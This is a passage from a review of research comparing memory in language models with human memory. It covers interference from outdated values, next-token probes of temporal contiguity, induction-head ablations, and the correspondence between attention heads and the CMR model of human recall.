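Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, offer a simple explanation of the decline. Suppose that an attention head has to choose between the current value of a key and k old ones, and that the current value's score is higher than each old one's by Δ. From the attention formula,

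share of the current value = 1 / (1 + k × exp(−Δ))

If Δ is 3, the current value gets 83% of the attention with 4 old values, 24% with 64 and 7% with 256. Its share falls because it has more competitors, while the current value itself is unchanged. With k old values, the log odds in its favour are Δ − ln(k), so the number of competitors has the same role in the formula as fan does in ACT-R. The share follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against ln(k), and the middle of the curve is nearly straight, much like the decline that Wang and Sun found.

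Real networks have many heads and layers, but some measurements agree with this account. In one test, 331 of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B were earlier values of the correct key. When the model made similar errors in dialogues, a simple classifier could still read the current value from its internal state. Redirecting attention to the current value corrected 678 of 711 such errors in Qwen2.5-3B, but a cruder version of the method corrected only 13 of 491 in the 14-billion-parameter model.

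The explanation leaves out one of Wang and Sun's own control experiments. They kept the stream the same length, with at least 125 values for each of the 46 keys, and changed only how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect with two keys and below 5% with all 46. Each key had the same number of old values in both cases, so the old values alone cannot have caused the failure. Having to give many answers at once evidently made a large difference.

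### How human is the pattern?

People also give outdated answers, but Wang and Sun point out two differences from language models. In earlier experiments, people's recall of the latest value stopped getting worse after a certain number of changes, and people could forget old values when told to. The comparison is loose, because a person with an ordinary memory span could not report 46 current values even without interference.

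Models also differ from people in which kind of interference is stronger. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested both kinds in 39 models by asking for either the first or the last value of each key in the same stream. With 300 values per key, average accuracy was about 25% for the first value and 3% for the last, and every model scored better overall on first values. In comparable human experiments, new learning usually disrupts memory of older material more than the reverse, although the result depends on the procedure.

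The gap varied widely between models. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 for first values and 170 for last values, while o1 scored 186 and 22. Some caution is warranted because five models have exactly the same score for first values, and GPT-5's matches o1's even though their accuracies with 300 values were 38% and 100%.

The studies also found different kinds of errors. Chattaraj and Raj found that less than 1% of errors were invented values, whereas Wang and Sun saw many at high loads. At low loads, the outdated answers in Chattaraj and Raj's experiment came mostly from early in the stream, but in Guo and colleagues' experiments they were more often recent values. Whether models favor early or recent values therefore seems to depend on the models and the format, so neither preference is a general feature of memory in language models.

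### Whether 2026 models still show it

Stronger models have largely overcome the simplest form of this interference. Guo and colleagues gave models 36 long conversations in which one item's value changed 256 times among many other updates, and asked only for the current value. In the control conversations, neutral text replaced the old values.

| Model | Gave current value | Gave old value | Correct in control |
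|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with brief reasoning | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 2 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 0 | 36 |

GPT-4o's perfect score in the control shows that the old values, not the length of the conversation, caused its errors. It also scored perfectly when the earlier updates belonged to other items, similar to how people's recall recovers when the material changes category. GPT-5's perfect score contrasts with its middling result for last values in Chattaraj and Raj's test, where it had to report 46 keys at once.

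Newer models still fail when each change depends on earlier ones. In another test, parcels or software builds moved between 16 slots in a log of 2,048 operations, and the model had to say what was in one slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, with 9 more answers cut off by the length limit. Both were right every time when given the final contents of the slots.

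Guo and colleagues present these failures as a harder version of the same problem. Thirteen of Opus's wrong answers named an old occupant of the slot, but after so many moves, most items have probably been in most slots, so almost any error would name an old occupant. In one published case, Opus correctly traced a parcel backwards through 210 moves and then misread a single operation. That looks more like an error in a long calculation than interference from an older memory.

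## Next-token probabilities as a test of temporal contiguity

GPT-5's perfect score in the interference test leaves no errors to compare with human ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by repeating one word from a list and reading the model's probabilities for the next word. If the model favoured neighbouring words as human recall does, these probabilities would peak around the repeated word's place in the list and fall gradually on both sides.

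### How the probe works

A group at Indiana University developed this test. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025), Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues used it on small GPT-2 models they had trained themselves. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (April 2026), by largely the same researchers, applies it to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each has a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions.

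The prompt contains 500 common English words in random order, followed by a second copy of the 251st word, with no instructions. Every word is a single token, so the model's next-token probabilities are also probabilities for whole words. A word's lag is its position relative to the first copy of the repeated word. In the list "lamp, river, coin, chair, cloud, boot", followed by another "coin", the word "chair" is at lag +1, "cloud" at +2 and "river" at −1. With 500 words, the lags run from −250 to +249.

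The words' meanings could easily hide any effect of their order. If the repeated word is "salt", "pepper" may get a high probability wherever it was in the list. The researchers therefore shuffled the words 5,000 times and averaged the probabilities at each lag. Each word lands at each lag about ten times, so words that are common in ordinary text raise the whole curve about equally. A particular pair such as "salt" and "pepper" comes up too rarely to even out, but it also has little effect on the average. If the model gave "pepper" a probability of 0.5 in one shuffle, that would add 0.5/5,000, or 0.0001, to the average at one lag.

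### A sharp peak without the human neighbourhood

The table shows where each model's probabilities peaked and the average probability, out of 1,000, of the word at lag +1. Guessing evenly among the 500 words would give each one 2 in 1,000. The published figures for the instruct versions start with one attention head switched off, so the table uses the values with one randomly chosen head switched off.

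| Model | Base: peak | Base: word at +1 | Instruct: peak | Instruct: word at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | nearly flat | 1.0 | nearly flat | 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | lag 0 | 0.6 | lag +1 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | lag +1 | 1.7 | lag +1 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | lag +1 | 71 | lag +1 | 5.0 |

Five of the eight versions had a clear peak at lag +1. Base Mistral instead tended to produce the repeated word again. Llama's curve was almost flat, with a slight rise at +1.

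No model showed the human pattern, in which the word just before the recalled one is also a likely choice and words two places away are the next most likely. In the experiment by Ward and colleagues, people's conditional response probability was .19 at lag −1 and .06 for longer backward moves. In the models, the word at lag −1 was no more probable than words hundreds of places away. Llama, Mistral and Gemma gave slightly higher probabilities to words near the end of the list, which is a weak recency effect.

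Four of the eight values are below an even guess, including the one for base Qwen, which still had a visible peak. This can happen because the models assigned much of their probability to words and punctuation that were not on the list. A low value therefore doesn't rule out a strong preference among the studied words, and comparing it with a human CRP requires dividing it by the total probability of those words. Suppose a model assigns the word at +1 a probability of 0.04 and each of the other 498 words 0.0001. The studied words then total about 0.09, and the word at +1 has 45% of that, close to the human CRP of .50. If the other words had 0.001 each, its share would be only 7%.

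The researchers describe the effect of instruction tuning on these temporal properties as relatively modest, with Mistral as the clearest exception. But in their tables, Gemma's probability for the word at +1 is about 14 times lower in the instruct version than in the base version, while Mistral's is about 70 times higher. These large changes in opposite directions may have little to do with memory, since the instruct versions received the same bare string of words as the base versions instead of the chat format they normally work with.

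All four model families date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers note that larger models might give different results.

### Removing induction heads

An induction head would produce a peak at +1. This type of attention head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. At the second "coin" in the short list above, it would attend to "chair". Mistry and colleagues had already found that their GPT-2 models lost the tendency towards serial order without these heads. Some of the heads also gave gradually less attention to words further ahead.

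To find the induction heads in the larger models, the researchers gave each model a sequence of 1,000 tokens twice in a row and calculated a score for every head:

induction score = (1/(N−1)) × Σ a(i, i−N+1)

Here N is 1,000, i runs over the tokens of the second copy except the last, and a(i, j) is the attention that token i gives to token j. The score is the average share of attention that token i gives to the token after its own earlier occurrence. A perfect induction head would score 1.

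The researchers then switched off heads, starting with the highest-scoring. For comparison, they switched off the same number of random heads from outside the top 300. In instruct Qwen, switching off 100 induction heads cut the probability at +1 from 5.4 to 0.2 in 1,000, while switching off 100 random heads raised it slightly, to 5.9. In instruct Mistral, the probability fell from 44 to 14 in 1,000 without the induction heads and rose to 69 without the random heads.

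Removing random heads raised the probability in most models. In base Llama, it rose from 1.0 to 9.3 in 1,000. The researchers suggest that some other heads normally counteract the tendency to continue the sequence. This would also help explain why Llama's curve is so flat with all heads in place.

The results for base Gemma are harder to interpret. Removing 100 induction heads reduced its probability at +1 from 71 to 2.1 in 1,000, but removing 100 random heads also reduced it to 4.8. The results for smaller numbers of heads are more informative. Removing 20 heads had about the same effect for both types, leaving the probability at 53 in 1,000 for induction heads and 48 for random ones. With 30 removed, the values were 2.1 and 22. The evidence that induction heads play a special role in this model therefore depends mostly on the change between 20 and 30 removed heads.

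In base Mistral, the induction scores averaged 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the researchers note that most heads in a model have similar scores. The random heads would then be nearly as good at this kind of matching as the induction heads. The scores also do not predict which models peak at +1. Base Mistral has the highest average score but is most likely to repeat the same word, whereas Qwen has the lowest average and does peak at +1.

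Results from removing very large numbers of heads deserve little weight, because in three of the four base models the probability is identical to five decimal places whether 150 or 250 random heads are removed. Such an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Removing induction heads from only the upper or lower half of the network reduced the peak less than removing the same number throughout, which suggests that the relevant heads are spread over many layers. Making the heads attend equally to everything also reduced the peak less than removing them did.

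### Serial recall with examples

The researchers also tested the heads on a task with a correct answer. Each prompt contained lists of 14 different letters, each followed by a copy in the same order, and then a new list for the model to copy. Mistral and Gemma did not reliably learn the task from these examples, but Llama and Qwen did. The table shows their CRP at lag +1, averaged over 50 prompts.

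| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruct | .98 | .28 | .90 | .12 | .21 |
| Llama, base | 1.00 | .64 | .80 | .10 | .50 |
| Qwen, instruct | .97 | .00 | 1.00 | .25 | .00 |
| Qwen, base | .97 | .00 | .60 | .08 | .17 |

The results with 50 heads removed are good evidence that induction heads matter for copying a list in order, especially in the instruct versions. With 100 removed, the difference shrank because removing random heads was also very damaging in most cases. This is unsurprising, since 100 heads are about a tenth or more of all the heads in these models. With only 25 removed, the difference was reversed in base Llama, which did slightly worse without random heads (.46) than without induction heads (.54).

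In instruct Qwen, the order reversed at 100 heads, but this may come from very few answers. The mean score of .25 has a standard deviation of .50, exactly what four usable lists would give if one scored 1 and the others 0. A list is unusable if the model has stopped producing letters from it, because there are then no transitions to count.

A model with a flat curve in the probe may still have information about order but not use it to predict the next word. Instruct Llama had a flat curve in the probe, where it saw 500 words with no task and gave the next word in the list less than 1 chance in 1,000. In the intact task, which included examples of what to do, it nearly always moved to the next letter, although the list was much shorter. Pink and colleagues also found that this version of Llama keeps track of where passages occurred in a novel.

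### The same peak without attention heads

Models without attention heads can also produce a peak at +1. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) ran two related probes on the instruct versions of the same four transformers and on three models that use a recurrent state. Two of these, Mamba 130M and Falcon3-Mamba 7B, are state-space models with no attention. The third, RecurrentGemma 9B, is a less clear test because it combines recurrent layers with attention to recent tokens.

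In the first probe, one word (the anchor) appeared several times, followed each time by a different run of random words, and the prompt ended with the anchor. All seven models gave higher probabilities to the words that had directly followed the anchor than to the words around them.

Mamba and Falcon-Mamba must have kept information in their fixed-size state about what followed the anchor. Two very different kinds of network produce a peak at +1, so the peak is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it.

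Mistral gave the highest probabilities to words that had followed the latest occurrences of the anchor, Falcon-Mamba to those that had followed the earliest, and RecurrentGemma to those that had followed either the earliest or the latest. Gemma gave the highest probabilities to words that had followed occurrences in the middle of the prompt when the anchor appeared only a few times, and later occurrences when it appeared more often. The transformers as a group showed no pattern that distinguished them from the other models.

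The second probe tested whether a model could use a cue to pick out one occurrence of the anchor. The prompt contained five episodes separated by 200 random words, each made up of a unique cue word, the shared anchor and a unique target word. It ended with one of the cues and the anchor. An induction head that matched only the anchor would have five equally good matches, so the model also had to use the cue before it.

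The four transformers and RecurrentGemma usually gave the correct target the highest probability, with smaller peaks at the targets of other episodes. These resemble the interference in the fan experiments, where the question also partly matches several facts. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable, particularly when the episode was close to the end. Their weakness near the end is surprising because new material can overwrite old material in a recurrent state. Falcon-Mamba also favoured early material in the first probe.

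According to the paper's abstract, retrieval was reliably weakest for episodes in the middle. But the detailed results offer little support for a general U-shaped curve. They mostly describe recency, with Llama, Mistral, Qwen and RecurrentGemma doing best on late episodes and worse on earlier ones.

Bajaj and colleagues removed induction heads from the transformers in the first probe. In 13 of 16 comparisons, this lowered the average probability at +1 more than removing random heads did. The median difference was only 0.000035. The comparisons also overlap, because each model's top 100 heads include its top 50, top 10 and top one.

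For the recurrent models, the researchers ranked channels, the individual numbers that a layer passes on, by how strongly each influenced the probability of the correct word. They then switched off the top 1%, 5% or 10%. Removing the top 5% cut the signal in the first probe by 98% in Mamba and 93% in Falcon-Mamba, compared with 6% and 11% for random channels. At 1%, random removal reduced the signal more than targeted removal in Falcon-Mamba.

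These drops look more impressive than those in the transformers, but the selection method made them more likely. The researchers chose the channels for their influence on the same probability they then measured, whereas they chose the attention heads by a separate score. The result shows that a small share of channels carries much of the signal, but not that those channels work like induction heads, which Bajaj and colleagues don't claim.

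### People and GPT-2 on repeated stories

*Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that compared people with GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. It used five passages of roughly 40 to 100 words from transcripts of spoken stories, each shown two to four times in a row. The 100 participants, who knew that the text would repeat, saw one word at a time for 0.4 seconds each. About every 13 words, the display stopped and they had 10 seconds to type the next word, with the previous ten words in view. GPT-2 Small was given the same passages, and the researchers checked whether its most probable next word was correct.

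When a passage was first shown, people and GPT-2 tended to predict the same words accurately. For one passage, the correlation between their accuracies was 0.87 on the first showing, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved modestly with each repetition, but GPT-2 was almost perfect after a single showing.

The falling correlation partly reflects GPT-2's near-perfect accuracy. When a model gets almost every word right, its accuracy varies too little between words to correlate strongly with how easy or hard people find them. The gap in accuracy is therefore stronger evidence than the falling correlation that people and the model relied on different kinds of memory.

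Vaidya and colleagues traced the model's success to its attention heads. From the sixth of its 12 layers onwards, many of them attended to the word that had followed the current one in an earlier showing. The researchers then tried to make the model more forgetful by adding a recency bias to the attention scores in one layer. For a word k places back, the bias was

bias(k) = α × k^(−c)

with separate values of α and c for each head. In an example with α = 0.373 and c close to 1, the bias multiplies the weight of the previous word by about 1.45, before the head rescales its weights to add up to 1. In a 65-word passage, the answer from the previous showing is 64 places back, and the bias multiplies its weight by only 1.006.

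The researchers fitted α and c to people's answers on one passage and tested the model on the other four. With the bias in the sixth layer, the model's correlation with people rose by 0.2 on repeated showings and fell by about 0.03 on the first showing. Its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 40%. Putting the bias in the ninth layer gave the largest gain in correlation and raised perplexity by only about 15%.

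The researchers tuned the bias to human answers, so the likeness was partly built in, although it carried over to new passages. The bias also helped in every layer, including those below the sixth, which Vaidya and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that induction heads may not be the only memory mechanism involved, or that changes in earlier layers disrupt the input the heads need.

Later researchers built recency into models during training, with mixed results. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) used a bias whose strength varied between heads, and the trained models' predictions matched people's reading times better than an ordinary transformer's did. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) used a decay modelled more closely on human memory. Its models learned language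 better but predicted reading times less well. Making a model forget more like a person evidently doesn't always make its other behaviour more human.

### Whether a repeated word is a fair test of free recall

The closest human counterpart to the probe is a task from Waugh and Norman's *Primary Memory* (1965), rather than free recall. Four Harvard students listened to lists of 16 digits. The last digit, which came with a tone, had occurred once before, and the students had to write down the digit that had followed it the first time. After correction for guessing, they were right only about 7% of the time when 12 digits had come in between. How fast the digits were read made little difference.

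FORRT's replication catalogue entry *Primary memory* lists two later attempts, both with mixed results. Participants again did better when fewer digits intervened, but presentation speed also affected performance.

The word at lag +1 is the only correct answer in this task, so people would also show a peak at +1, at least over short distances. In the models' version, about 250 words separate the answer from the repeated word, whereas the students could recall almost nothing at much shorter distances. The graded human curves come from much shorter lists, of at most 15 words in the experiment by Ward and colleagues and at most 40 in Murdock's.

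A person in free recall has chosen the previous word and is trying to recall more of the list. In the probe, the researchers supply that word, and the model only predicts how a strange piece of text will continue. One repeated word could mean that the list is about to start again from that point, which would make the word at +1 the obvious prediction and the word at −1 a poor one. The height of the peak may depend on how strongly the model predicts this repetition. Mistry and colleagues give the lack of instructions as one reason not to draw direct parallels with people.

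Some evidence from people supports the idea behind the probe. *Temporal associations supporting repetitions in free recall* describes experiments with lists in which one word appears twice, for example in 6th and 12th place. If seeing the word again brings back the context of its first appearance, people should recall it more often after the words next to that appearance (the 5th and 7th) than after those next to the second (the 11th and 13th). Lohnas and colleagues report that the words people recalled right after a repeated word also suggest that the repetition brought back the earlier context. In people, a repeated word can therefore cue the words around its first appearance, but these participants were trying to recall a list.

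Rehearsal might also explain part of the difference. *Free recall of semantically related words reveals similarity structure* notes that people may link neighbouring words partly because they rehearse them together during study. Someone who silently repeats "river, coin, river, coin" has practised going from "coin" back to "river". The models have no comparable chance to rehearse the list, so even a model that retrieved words much as people do might lack the backward half of the curve.

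In a closer test, researchers would tell the model to recall the words in any order and give it a first word from the middle of a short list. They could include examples with varied recall orders so that the model didn't simply learn to copy. After each word, they would record the probabilities of the words not yet recalled and rescale them to add up to 1, putting them on the same scale as a human CRP. If the word at −1 still had no advantage, the model's expectation that a repeated list will continue forwards could no longer explain why.

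## Attention heads compared with a model of human recall

When researchers repeated a word from a list, the models' output peaked at the word that had followed it in the list (lag +1) and showed hardly any of the human preference for other nearby words. Attention inside a model can look more like human recall. Some heads give their highest score to the word that followed the repeated one, lower scores to later words, and still lower scores to the words just before it.

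In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) argued that an induction head carries out much the same steps as the context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), an influential theory of how people search their memory. The correspondence is exact in some parts and loose in others, and telling which is which requires a little of CMR's mathematics.

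### How CMR explains the order of recall

CMR assumes that the mind keeps a running trace of recent experience, which psychologists call the temporal context. This is a mental state, whereas a language model's context is a text. Each studied word changes the temporal context a little:

t(i) = ρ × t(i−1) + β × tIN(i)

Here t(i) is the temporal context vector after word i, and tIN(i) is what the word contributes to it. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the context drifts, and ρ shrinks the old context to keep the vector's length at 1.

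In the simplest version, every word has its own entry in the vector and contributes a 1 there and a 0 everywhere else. Then ρ = √(1 − β²), so a β of 0.7 gives a ρ of about 0.714. The table shows the temporal context just before each of five studied words. The last column shows how much remains of the person's state from before the list began.

| Before studying | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Entry 5 | Earlier state |
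|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Word 2 | .70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .71 |
| Word 3 | .50 | .70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .51 |
| Word 4 | .36 | .50 | .70 | 0 | 0 | .36 |
| Word 5 | .25 | .36 | .50 | .70 | 0 | .26 |

The similarity of two temporal contexts is their dot product. It is 0.71 for contexts one step apart, 0.51 for two steps and 0.36 for three, because each new word multiplies the existing context by 0.714.

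During study, CMR links each word to the temporal context just before it. It stores these links in two matrices, one for retrieving a context from a word and the other for retrieving a word from a context. Recall starts from the context at the end of the list, which has a similarity of 0.71 to the context stored with word 5 and 0.19 to the one stored with word 1. This difference gives CMR a recency effect.

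Suppose the person recalls word 3. The word now adds a mixture to the temporal context:

tIN = (1 − γ) × word 3's own entry + γ × the temporal context stored with word 3

The temporal contexts stored with words 4 and 5 contain word 3's entry, but those stored with words 1 and 2, which came before it, do not. The entry can therefore cue only later words. The temporal context stored with word 3 is equally similar to the contexts stored before and after it, so it cues earlier and later words alike. Howard calls recovering this context a "jump back in time".

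The next table combines the two parts with γ = 0.8. The last column gives each word's chance of recall, which is proportional to exp(5 × mixture), and excludes word 3, which the person has already said. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the state the person was in before recalling word 3.

| Word | Lag | Match with word 3's entry | Match with the stored context | Mixture | Chance of recall |
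|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 | .51 | .41 | 11% |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | .71 | .57 | 24% |
| 4 | +1 | .70 | .71 | .71 | 48% |
| 5 | +2 | .50 | .51 | .51 | 17% |

The result shows contiguity in both directions and a forward advantage. It is also close to the averages from Ward and colleagues' participants, such as .50 at lag +1 and .19 at lag −1. The close match depends heavily on convenient choices of γ and the multiplier 5. With γ below about 0.7, word 5 would overtake word 2.

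Evidence from amnesia supports the division into two parts. If brain damage lowered γ, people should lose backward transitions more than forward ones. Howard cites a study that found a more lopsided contiguity effect in patients with medial temporal lobe damage.

Strict serial order is a special case of the same equations. If β is 1 and γ is 0, the temporal context holds only the latest word, so word 3 cues only word 4. *A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall* (Lohnas, 2024) examines how well one theory of this type handles both serial and free recall.

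A known weakness of CMR is that its similarities fall exponentially, which ties contiguity to one timescale. People show contiguity over seconds in the laboratory and over hours when a phone delivers the words during their day. Howard argues that no exponential curve can cover that range.

### Two ways to build an induction head

When the list "lamp, river, coin, chair, cloud, boot" is followed by another "coin", an induction head has to attend from the second "coin" to "chair". A single head normally can't do this, because the vector for "chair" starts with no record of the word before it. Researchers who analyzed small two-layer transformers found two solutions, each of which uses a helper head in the layer below.

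In K-composition, the helper attends from every token to the one before it and copies that earlier token's identity into the current token's vector. The vector for "chair" then includes the information that "coin" came before it. At the second "coin", the induction head's query for "coin" matches this part of the key for "chair", and the head passes on the value for "chair". The K stands for "key" because the helper changes the induction head's keys.

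In Q-composition, the helper acts at the second "coin". It attends to the first "coin" and copies its position, 3. The induction head uses that position to form a query for position 4, where it finds "chair".

Both circuits predict "chair", so a peak at lag +1 doesn't show which one a model uses. Ji-An and colleagues compared CMR with Q-composition because both first recover where a word occurred and then use that to find another word.

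### The mapping, line by line

| CMR | Q-composition circuit | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for a word | Token embedding, the vector for a token's identity | Same role |
| Temporal context before a word | Position embedding, the vector for a token's place | Analogy |
| Word-to-context matrix | Helper head, which finds the earlier copy and returns its position | Same arithmetic apart from the softmax |
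| What a word contributes from before the experiment | Feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately | Same role |
| Updating the temporal context | Adding the helper's output to the token's vector | Analogy |
| Context-to-word matrix | Induction head, which matches positions and returns a word | Same arithmetic apart from the softmax |
| Comparing the result with the studied words | Final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary | Same role |

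The exact part concerns the matrices. CMR builds the word-to-context matrix by adding up one product for each studied word. When a word f(k) comes back, the matrix returns

M × f(k) = Σ t(i−1) × (f(i)·f(k))

In attention terms, f(k) is the query, each f(i) is a key and each t(i−1) is a value. The sum weights each value by the match between its key and the query. An attention head does the same if it skips the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights adding up to 1. This is called linear attention. In the five-word example, f(i)·f(3) is 1 for word 3 and 0 for the others, so the sum returns the temporal context stored with word 3.

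This identity is correct, but it isn't specific to CMR. Howard derives the same formula for a much simpler model of cued recall, which links the two words of a pair and has no temporal context. Any theory that stores associations as a sum of such products is a form of linear attention. CMR differs from those theories in its drifting temporal context, which corresponds to the position embedding in the mapping only by analogy.

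Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge this difference. CMR builds each temporal context from the previous one and the latest word, so a different list produces different temporal contexts. A model such as GPT-2 learns one vector for each position and uses it for every list. CMR also gets from word 3's temporal context to word 4's by adding word 3, whereas the induction head has to learn in training that a query containing position 3 should match a key containing position 4.

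Eleven of the twelve models they measured don't have position vectors of this kind. Pythia, Qwen, Mistral and Llama use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position and adds nothing to the values. A helper head in these models could copy a position only if an earlier step had computed it. That is possible, since Pink and colleagues found a head in Llama 3.1 whose values shift with position in the text. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that deep transformers might build up something like a temporal context in their token vectors, layer by layer, but they did not test this.

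The translation networks that preceded transformers come closer to the recurrence in CMR. Salvatore and Zhang (2025) matched them with CMR in *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory*. One recurrent network reads the words and updates a state after each one, much as CMR updates the temporal context. Another produces the output while attending to the stored states. The softmax in these networks also has a counterpart in CMR, which uses one to choose which word to recall.

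Salvatore and Zhang's derivation equates attention with the average of what CMR would recover over many recalls, although they describe attention and the recovery of temporal context as equivalent. If words 2 and 4 are equally likely to be recalled, CMR recalls one of them and recovers its temporal context, whereas attention supplies a blend of both contexts. Salvatore and Zhang also point out that a rival theory, Search of Associative Memory, has similar support from human data but doesn't involve recovering earlier temporal contexts. A network that worked exactly like CMR would therefore match a good theory of human recall, but not necessarily the correct one.

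### Fitting CMR to heads in twelve models

Ji-An and colleagues also measured how closely real attention heads follow CMR's curves. They tested GPT-2 small, eight sizes of Pythia, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Each prompt listed 100 common English words in random order, then repeated the list in the same order. For every word in the second copy, they recorded the raw scores (before the softmax) that each head gave to the words around that word's first occurrence, from lag −5 to lag +5.

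For each head, they then searched for the version of CMR with the most similar curve. They could adjust four parameters: β during study, β during recall, γ, and a scale factor. The grid for the first three contained 4,620 combinations. The result is the CMR distance:

CMR distance = average over lags of (CMR value − attention score)² ÷ variance of the attention scores

If the variance is taken across the lags, a distance of 0 means a perfect fit, and a flat line at the head's average score would get a distance of 1.

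The table shows the average distances for the heads that most resembled ideal induction heads. For comparison, Ji-An and colleagues fitted a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, also with four parameters.

| Heads with the highest induction scores | CMR | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| Top 50 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Top 100 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Top 200 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

CMR evidently fits these heads well, but its very large advantage over the Gaussian is harder to believe. One of the Gaussian's parameters moves the whole curve up or down, so the Gaussian can always become a flat line at the average score. Distances of about 1 would mean that the best Gaussians fit hardly better than that line. But when a curve has a clear peak at lag +1, a narrow Gaussian centred there should fit much better than a flat line. Perhaps the search often failed to find the best Gaussian, or the variance in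 the formula means something else. Either way, the comparison adds little evidence beyond the low CMR distances.

CMR can produce curves of many shapes, which matters when interpreting a good fit. With β at 1 and γ at 0, it gives a single spike at lag +1. With a lower β, it gives a gradual slope on the forward side, and with γ at 1 it gives similar slopes on both sides. Ji-An and colleagues found that CMR also closely fitted a head in GPT-2 that attends mostly to the earlier copy of the same word. People in free recall rarely say a word twice in a row, so the head's pattern is not a human one. A low distance means that some version of CMR has the same shape as the head's curve, but that version may fit no human participant.

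The fitted parameters are therefore more informative than the distance. In the best-fitting heads, both values of β were high and in a similar range to values from human experiments. A lone spike needs a β of 1, so these values rule it out, but a gradual slope could also have other explanations. For example, if nearby positions have similar vectors, a head whose query matches position 4 will also give position 5 a fairly high score, and fitting CMR to its curve will give a β below 1.

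Heads with a CMR distance below 0.5 were most common in the middle and later layers. Ji-An and colleagues chose this threshold partly by looking at the heads' curves, and noticed that many curves with distances between 0.6 and 0.8 no longer resembled human ones. A stricter threshold of 0.1 gave similar results in GPT-2 and Pythia.

### Removing the heads that CMR fits best

To find out whether these heads matter for ordinary text, Ji-An and colleagues switched off the 10% of heads with the lowest CMR distances in each model. For comparison, they switched off the same number of random heads. They tested the models on 2,000 passages from the web and calculated

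in-context learning score = prediction error at the 500th token − prediction error at the 50th token

A model that uses earlier text well predicts the 500th token better than the 50th, so its score is negative. If the error is 3.2 at the 500th token and 3.6 at the 50th, the score is 3.2 − 3.6 = −0.4.

In most models, removing the CMR-like heads lowered the score more than removing random heads did. The difference was clearest in models that scored well when intact, such as GPT-2 and Qwen-7B. The Pythia models scored close to zero even when intact, so their scores had little room to fall.

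Ji-An and colleagues are cautious about this result. Other heads may compensate when some are missing, which can hide part of an effect. The removed heads may also matter for reasons unrelated to their human-like curves. For example, many of the heads with low CMR distances are induction heads, which earlier work had already shown help models use the text so far. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing heads that are equally good at finding the next word but differ in how well CMR fits them. Ji-An and colleagues did not make this comparison.

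They also leave open whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger transformers, and whether their findings hold for models they did not test. The newest model they tested is from 2024. Later studies have built on this work without repeating the CMR fit. For example, Bajaj and colleagues used its induction score to choose which attention heads to remove.

### How the pattern develops during training

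Pythia's developers saved copies of the models at many points in training, so Ji-An and colleagues could track how the curves changed. Both values of β rose over the first ten saved copies they examined, while the models rapidly got better at predicting the repeated list. In the middle layers of the smallest model, the scale factor also rose, which made differences between lags more pronounced. Similarly, people who recall more words tend to move between neighbouring words more consistently.

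Ji-An and colleagues suggest that a β just below 1 might be useful because, if a person fails to store or retrieve the next word, some activation of the word after it lets recall continue. This argument makes sense for human memory, which loses words, but is less convincing for a transformer, whose keys and values for every word remain intact throughout the test.

Mistry and colleagues followed the same development in their GPT-2 models. They gave each model 500 words twice in the same order and looked for heads whose raw attention score at lag +1 was higher than at any other lag from −10 to +10. They subtracted the general preference for recent words and fitted an exponential curve to the forward side:

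score at lag L = a × exp(−L/τ)

The time constant τ is the number of words over which the score falls to about 37% of its starting value. The table covers the training of GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, on Wikipedia articles.

| Training steps | Heads that peak at +1 | Average induction score | Average τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.0007 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.0006 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 0.0012 | 5.0 |
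| 2,000 | 16 | 0.0019 | 6.4 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 0.0024 | 3.1 |

Chance could explain the four heads that peaked at lag +1 before training, since with 21 possible lags, random curves would peak there in about seven of the 144 heads. The number rose above chance between 500 and 1,000 training steps, from 3 to 19. The output also began to favour the word at lag +1 strongly after roughly 1,000 steps. Removing induction heads that made up only about 5% of the total abolished this preference.

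An average induction score of 0.0024 is very low on a scale that goes up to 1, and only about three and a half times the value before training. The same network reached 0.05 when Mistry and colleagues trained it on a sample of ten billion tokens from the web. But its curves were then often too irregular to calculate time constants, so the figures for τ come from the weaker induction heads.

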